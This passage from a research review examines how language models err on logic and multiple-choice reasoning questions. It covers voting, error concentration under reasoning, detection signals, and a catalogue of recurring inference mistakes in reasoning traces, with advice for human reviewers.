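Ku's claim fits the 77-question test of April 2025 better. The vote corrected neither of GPT-5's two errors on that test. Both were on logical-reasoning questions, where its five answers differed on only one question, so it must have given the same wrong answer all five times to at least one of them. But the vote did correct two of Claude Opus 4's five errors. The five most accurate models made only 12 errors in total, too few to establish a pattern, and the vote corrected three of them.

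### How reasoning concentrates errors

A vote corrects occasional slips, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes such repeated mistakes more common. The study took eight samples per problem from each of eight open models on 1,171 problems, for a total of 74,944 samples. Three of the five datasets contain mathematics problems without answer options. The other two, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, contain multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge.

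The key comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The same model therefore served as its own control. For each problem, Althoubi calculated a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same:

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer appears. Suppose a model answers the street-lamp item eight times, choosing the correct option, C, three times, D four times and B once. For the five wrong answers, *C* = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.6.

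Turning on reasoning raised the average index for both models on all five datasets. With Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond. A reasoning model makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be on unusually tricky questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, but their consistency is good evidence that reasoning concentrates errors in these models.

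Voting was still useful. With reasoning on, the models got fewer than half the samples right on 14% of problems, compared with 37% with reasoning off. A wrong majority was therefore less common overall, although a wrong answer was more likely to recur. Agreement also remained a fairly good signal of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning and 0.89 without on the four datasets other than the main mathematics set.

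Errors that recur in every sample are the hardest to find. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested several detection methods, and all did much worse on these errors than on errors that varied. Althoubi reports that the AUROC of one method, based on how much the answers vary in meaning, fell from 0.88 on varying errors to 0.46 on constant ones. This is expected, because such a method cannot separate wrong answers that never vary from right answers that never vary.

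#### When answer probability points the wrong way

The probability of the answer token can be misleading too. Althoubi trained a simple formula to predict correctness from six signals, including agreement and trace length. For Qwen3-8B, a higher answer probability raised the predicted chance that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. For Qwen3-32B, a higher answer probability lowered the predicted chance in both modes.

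A likely reason is that the reasoning trace settles the answer before the model writes the letter. If a long argument for D ends with "so the argument requires option", D is almost certain to come next, however bad the argument is. The answer probability then mostly reflects how firmly the trace reached its conclusion. However, the formula combined answer probability with five other signals, so the negative weight shows that a higher probability predicted error once the others were taken into account, not that it would do so alone.

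Weighting the votes by confidence did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods across eight models and five datasets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose a different answer only 1.5% of the time. Ku's reward model, by contrast, chose among samples by the quality of their reasoning.

Hesitant wording predicted errors mostly because it tracked output length. The number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's traces predicted errors on the main mathematics set with an AUROC of 0.81. After Althoubi adjusted for output length, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

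### A red herring in an economics exam

Akimitsu reports a seemingly contrary result. Adding an irrelevant passage, or red herring, to a problem lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points from 58.7%, and models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. The experiment used 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a red herring, and 38 models answered every version five times. The red herring was typically 37 words long and did not change the correct answer.

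The models differed in how often their answers changed. Akimitsu scored consistency as (5 − *a*) ÷ 5, where *a* is the number of times the answer changed over the five runs. The red herring lowered consistency by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that models without reasoning settle on one wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers.

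The effect is small, about one extra change of answer in 13 sets of five runs for reasoning models. Only five models had no reasoning mode. The score also counts right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't directly show that any model repeated the same wrong answer.

The models also rated problems with a red herring as slightly easier, by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, although they got more of them wrong. The difference in ratings could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The models gave these ratings in separate conversations, without solving the problems, so the ratings don't measure confidence in an answer.

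The wrong answers did not look suspicious either. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 85% of responses with the red herring and 86% without it. Responses were about as long in both cases, so their length would not have revealed the errors.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, and Akimitsu found that a red herring makes reasoning models less consistent. Both can be true because the two findings rest on different measures. A model that wavers between the right answer and one tempting distractor fits both. Suppose a reasoning model answers the street-lamp item C, D, C, D, C. Its two wrong answers match, so its collision index is 1, the highest possible. But its answer changed four times, so its consistency score is 0.2, the lowest possible.

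The studies also compare different things. Althoubi measured the effect of switching reasoning on, while Akimitsu measured the effect of adding a red herring and compared it between groups of models, which differ in much more than reasoning.

Randomness may also have contributed. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Althoubi set it to 0.6 for every model. Akimitsu set it to zero, which should make answers nearly repeatable, but OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1 ignore the setting. The reasoning models' answers could therefore vary more. This can't explain the whole result, since each model had the same setting with and without the red herring, but it could have made a change easier to see in some models than in others.

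Althoubi's evidence is stronger on the narrower question of whether reasoning makes a model repeat its wrong answers, because it measures wrong answers directly and keeps the model the same. But it comes from two related models, and neither study used logic exams. Calculating the collision index for Akimitsu's responses would show whether the reasoning models switched between right and wrong answers or among several wrong ones.

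### Using agreement to choose what to review

How reliably agreement indicates a correct answer depends on the model and the questions. On the older LSAT questions, at most 10 of GPT-5's 962 unanimous answers (about 1%) were wrong. Agreement can be much less reliable on hard questions. Althoubi cites a 2026 audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because the students who collected the answers didn't record the exact model versions.

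A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Ask each question at least five times in separate conversations. Shuffle the options each time and match the answers by wording. In Ding's audit, shuffling lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that much of the agreement came from the position of the options.
2. Review every question on which the answers differ, even if four out of five agree.
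3. Review a random sample of the unanimous answers too. The sample must be large if errors are rare. With 10 errors among 962 unanimous answers, a reviewer would need to read about 250 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.
4. Test any confidence cut-off on the model that will use it. When Althoubi trained an estimator on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models, its ECE was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for one trained on Olmo 3 itself.

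Disagreement is a reason to review an item, but agreement is not proof that the answer is right, and it leaves the reasons unchecked.

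## The mistakes that recur and how they show in a trace

Someone still has to read the traces that these checks flag, and knowing the common mistakes helps. On logic exams, most mistakes are in the inference. *GRACE* (2026) classified the faulty steps in models' reasoning on LogiQA and ReClor, and attributed about 99% of them to inference and 1% to grounding, meaning how well a step matches the text.

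Of about 11,000 faulty inferences, 28.0% ignored a stated rule or condition, 26.4% reversed a logical or causal relationship, 24.4% concluded more than the evidence supports, and 21.2% misidentified what the argument claims. These categories are rough, and their nearly equal shares partly reflect how the researchers merged 53 program-generated clusters of errors into four. Misidentifying a claim also sounds like a reading error, although it counts as inference here, so the 1% may understate how often models misread these passages.

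### Two traces that look alike

The form of a trace is little guide to whether it contains such a mistake. Ku prints the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and its 7-billion-parameter version on the playing-card question. In that question, New France's playing-card money of 1685 is the evidence that Massachusetts's paper currency of 1690 was not the first.

The small model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the two traces have much the same structure. In both, the model restates the passage, identifies the conclusion, looks for the assumption the argument needs, goes through options A to E in order, and rechecks its choice before answering. The small model's trace is longer, at 6,990 characters compared with 5,202.

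DeepSeek-R1 identifies that the conclusion is about paper currency while the evidence is about playing cards. It checks that the argument would fail if the cards weren't made of paper, and chooses A. The small model comes close when it writes that the researcher is assuming the cards were a form of paper currency, but it then treats that assumption as fact and rejects A because of a date. Option A refers to cards in the late 1600s, which the model first interprets as after 1685 and later as the 1660s or 1670s.

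The model chooses C instead, that people in Massachusetts had no playing cards before 1690. The negation test rules this out, because New France would still have issued its currency first even if they had owned cards earlier. The model has treated people owning cards as the same thing as a government issuing them as money.

A reader who skimmed both traces for structure would accept them, because the signs of trouble are in details such as the two incompatible readings of one date. The other small model in Ku's study produced 26,514 characters on this question, including a claim that the passage doesn't mention China, although China appears in the passage's first sentence.

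### Taking a sufficient condition for a necessary one

One recurring mistake is to treat a sufficient condition as a necessary one. For example, a passage states that anyone with a staff card may enter an archive, and the trace contains the conclusion that Ines may not enter because she has no card. A card is sufficient for entry, but the passage doesn't make it necessary, and there may be day passes for visitors. In a trace, this mistake often appears as a change from "if" or "anyone who" to "only if" or "must". A theorem prover will mark the step as undecided, and a visitor with a day pass is the counterexample.

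On assumption questions, a model can also confuse the two when it interprets the question. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ-32B did this on the playing-card question. Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking described the task correctly but still judged option A by whether the argument depended on it. An evaluator can catch this misreading by comparing the description of the task in the trace with the wording of the question.

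There is no good estimate of how often models confuse necessary and sufficient conditions. The 26.4% for reversed relationships in *GRACE* also includes mistakes about cause and effect. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) lists defects, most of them mathematical, from three models' traces. The list includes errors about necessity and sufficiency, so the problem isn't limited to exam questions.

### Accepting an option that claims too much

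Suppose a passage describes four clinics that began opening later in the evening, three of which then had fewer missed appointments. A model chooses the option "Opening later reduces missed appointments at any clinic" on the grounds that "the passage shows later opening works", and nothing in its trace addresses the words "at any clinic". Strong words such as "any", "always" and "only" are worth looking for in the chosen option, and then in the reasoning. The evaluator can also ask what would make the option false. Here, one clinic without an improvement is enough, and the fourth clinic did not improve.

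*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) reports a similar mistake by GPT-4.1-mini on the LSAT's old ordering and grouping puzzles. The model treated statements as necessarily true when they held in only some of the possible arrangements. GPT-4.1 assigned the error categories. It was given the correct answer for each failed trace and had to find the earliest point where the reasoning went wrong.

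### Matching words instead of following the argument

In trace 1 of the street-lamp item, the model chose C because that option "mentions reporting, as the passage does". Reasons like this point to a shared word or topic without explaining how the option affects the argument.

A simple way to check whether a model followed the argument or only matched the word "reporting" is to reword option C without it, for example as "The drop does not come wholly from victims failing to tell the police." A model that followed the argument should still choose C.

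There appears to be no published rate for this mistake. Akimitsu's red-herring experiment showed that irrelevant text lowers accuracy, but not that shared words were the cause. In the playing-card question, option C repeats "playing cards", "Massachusetts" and "1690" from the passage. The repetition may have led the small model to choose C, though its trace doesn't prove this.

### Treating "not shown" as "false", or the reverse

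One recurring mistake is to call a claim false when the passage leaves it unknown. Suppose a passage reports that burglaries fell in the town centre and gives no figures for the suburbs. The claim that burglaries fell in the suburbs is unknown, but a trace may include the reasoning that it is false because "the passage does not support it". The reverse mistake is to call a claim unknown when the passage rules it out. If the passage states that every lamp in the centre is new, the claim that one of them is ten years old is false, even if the passage never discusses that lamp.

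In both cases, the trace tends to show the model looking for a sentence that matches the claim. The model should instead check whether the claim could be true given the passage, and whether it could be false. A theorem prover can do both checks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning*, counted both mistakes in HexLogicAgent, a system that leads a language model through several stages of reasoning to an answer of "true", "false" or "unknown". With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, it averaged 89.4% across five benchmarks. Its errors were:

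| Correct answer | System's answer | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | 36.0% |
| False | Unknown | 28.4% |
| Unknown | False | 15.5% |
| Unknown | True | 9.0% |
| True | False | 5.8% |
| False | True | 5.4% |

64.4% of the errors were "unknown" answers to questions that had a definite answer, and 24.5% were definite answers where none was warranted. The proportions varied between benchmarks. On ProofWriter, unwarranted definite answers made up 40.7% of the errors.

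These figures come from comparing answers with the answer key, so they don't depend on anyone's reading of the traces. But errors in the key can distort them, and Brunello and colleagues found wrong labels in FOLIO, one of the five benchmarks.

It is less clear that the model is the cause. HexLogicAgent's rules return "unknown" in several cases where its own checks conflict, which may account for some of the 64.4%. The mix of questions also matters. If "unknown" were the correct answer to a third of the questions, and these were as hard as the others, they would produce a third of the errors, which is not far above the actual 24.5%.

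Singh and colleagues found both mistakes in GPT-4.1-mini on FOLIO. When they added warnings about the model's most common errors to the prompt, its accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.3%. This suggests that GPT-4.1's error categories were useful, but it is only weak evidence that the labels were right, because in a separate comparison, advice based on ten failed traces, without any categories, produced about two thirds of the gain.

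On assumption questions, a version of this mistake can lead a model to eliminate the correct answer. In Ku's study, the passage didn't specify what the cards were made of, so the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning cast doubt on the option that they were made of paper, as if an assumption had to be stated.

### Overlooking a possible case

In the puzzle about three talks, Kim speaks before Lee, and Mo doesn't speak first. A trace reads, "Kim goes first, then Lee, then Mo. So Lee must speak second." This omits the order Kim-Mo-Lee, which also fits the rules. The word "must" after a single arrangement is a warning that the model may have overlooked others. A short program or a theorem prover can list all the valid arrangements.

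This is the best-measured mistake in current models. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 195 long logic problems in Chinese, with 922 sub-questions and no answer options. The models answered 67% to 93% of the sub-questions correctly. The table shows the five most relevant of nine error types, as a percentage of each model's errors.

| Model | Missed valid cases | Added invalid cases | Misread a rule or condition | Confused "possible" with "necessary", or "some" with "all" | Right content, wrong final answer |
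|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.6 | 27.1 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 11.8 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.7 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 44.6 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.4 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.4 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The first two columns show enumeration errors, which together make up 50% to 64% of each model's errors. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as it added invalid ones. The researchers take this as a sign that models rule out possibilities too early.

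A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chose the label that best described each error. Its labels for missed and added cases are probably the most reliable, because these errors can be found by comparing the tested model's list with the reference list. The cause of an error is harder to identify, because a model that misreads a rule may then miss a case, and the label records only one of these mistakes. The percentages also depend on the questions, many of which ask for every possible case or an exact count. On a multiple-choice exam, a missed case matters only if it would change the verdict on an option.

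The length of a trace can help identify wrong answers, but the pattern varies by model. On the hardest third of the problems, Claude Opus 5's traces had a median of 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong, so a short trace from this model is worth checking. GLM-5.3 and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro produced longer traces when they were wrong, at every level of difficulty.

A second model may not catch a misread rule. To produce the reference answers, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translate the problems into logic for a solver, and a human expert reviewed the results. Even where the two translations led to the same answer, both needed correcting for 27.0% of the questions.

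### Bringing in outside facts

A trace on the street-lamp item might include the line "D is right, because criminologists have found that burglars avoid light." The passage contains no such finding. Asking the model to cite a sentence of the passage for every premise will expose claims like this. Some background knowledge is legitimate, such as the fact that a leather card is not paper currency, so a person has to decide which claims to allow.

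A model can also reach the right answer by using outside facts, and its score does not show this. *DivLogicEval* (2025) points out that on ReClor and LogiQA, it is unclear whether a better score comes from better logic or better common sense. Its own questions have counterintuitive content, so ordinary knowledge is unlikely to help.

*HyperLogic* tested three leading models on 200 of these questions, and they scored between 77.5% and 80.5%. The same models scored at least 97% on three other logic tests. The unfamiliar content may partly explain the lower scores, but the tests also differ in other ways, and some of the apparent errors could be faults in the answer key.

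### Rejecting a distractor for a bad reason

Suppose a trace on the street-lamp item chooses C and rejects B "because the passage does not mention other towns". B is wrong, but this reason would also eliminate C, since the passage doesn't mention residents reporting fewer burglaries either. Applying each reason for rejection to the chosen option is a quick way to find such mistakes. A strict grader using the option-by-option rubric will catch the rest.

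When a model dismisses an option as "irrelevant" without saying why, the grader has no reasoning to check. Kimi K2 Thinking rejected options D and E of the playing-card question with that one word, though it had given short reasons against B and C. Kawabata and Sugawara's figures on reasons for rejecting options cover only older models.

### Reasoning well and then picking the wrong letter

A model can reason soundly to one option and then give the letter of another, as in this trace, where the reasoning supports C: "Without C, there may have been no real fall to explain. D claims more than the argument needs. The answer is D." An evaluator can catch this by having a program or a second model identify the option that the reasoning supports, without seeing the final answer, and then comparing that option with the final answer.

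*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sorts such cases into three categories. The models answered five-option questions on arithmetic and simple deduction, with "something else" as the last option. The percentages are shares of all outputs in which the reasoning, the choice or both were wrong.

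| Category | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong option | The model works out a valid answer but chooses an option that doesn't match it, for example after a slip in converting units. | Llama 3 8B: about 9% |
| "Something else" misunderstood | The model's answer isn't listed, and it keeps recalculating to fit a listed number. | Gemma 7B: about 29%. Llama 3 8B: about 14% |
| No option | The model reasons correctly but never makes a choice. | Mainly GPT-4o, with no rate given |

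Three trained students labelled the outputs by hand. Each read a different set and the first author checked a random selection, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree. The labels are probably fairly accurate, though, because the tasks were simple.

Errors in the second category were common in some models. On arithmetic questions where "something else" was always correct, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly 80.0% of the time but chose correctly only 16.7% of the time. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 54.0% and 2.0%. GPT-4o, by contrast, chose correctly 97.7% of the time.

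This mistake seems rare in current models on ordinary questions. It accounts for 2.6% to 5.5% of the errors in *HyperLogic*. GPT-5.6 Sol makes it on about 4 of every 1,000 sub-questions.

This mistake is more common when the options combine several claims, as the compound items in LogiHard showed. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) tested options of the form "A and B", "A or B" and "neither A nor B". Models did worst on "neither … nor", with a macro F1 of 13.9 on common-sense questions. When the model judged only the single claims and a program combined the results, the score rose to 76.8. Part of the gain may come from adjustments to the model's scores, fitted on training examples, but much of the difficulty evidently lay in combining the judgments.

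### Which mistakes current models and people make

The evidence on current models is uneven. A dash in the table means that there appears to be no direct measurement.

| Mistake | Leading models of 2026 | Older or smaller models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient taken for necessary | — | Several 2025 reasoning models, on one LSAT question | LSAC uses the confusion as a distractor |
| Claiming too much | 3.5% to 9.5% of errors confuse "possible" with "necessary" or "some" with "all" | GPT-4.1-mini | Students have trouble with the negation test |
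| Matching words | — | — | — |
| "Not shown" and "false" | — | DeepSeek-V3.2 in an agent, GPT-4.1-mini | — |
| Overlooked case | 23% to 50% of errors | GPT-4.1-mini | Reasoning is harder with more possibilities to keep in mind |
| Outside facts | — | — | LawHub warns against choosing an option just because it is true |
| Bad reason against a distractor | — | InstructGPT and others from 2022 and 2023 | Yes, but less often than those models |
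| Right reasoning, wrong letter | 2.6% to 5.5% of errors | Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o | Volunteers lost few points on compound items |

In the psychological studies that Junias and Pacheco cite, people found "and" easier than "or", and "neither … nor" hardest, as models do. Junias and Pacheco caution that this similarity doesn't mean models reason as people do. But it matters when choosing reviewers, because someone who tends to take a sufficient condition for a necessary one may well accept a trace that does the same. Reviewers should therefore first answer some questions of the same type and explain why each distractor is wrong.
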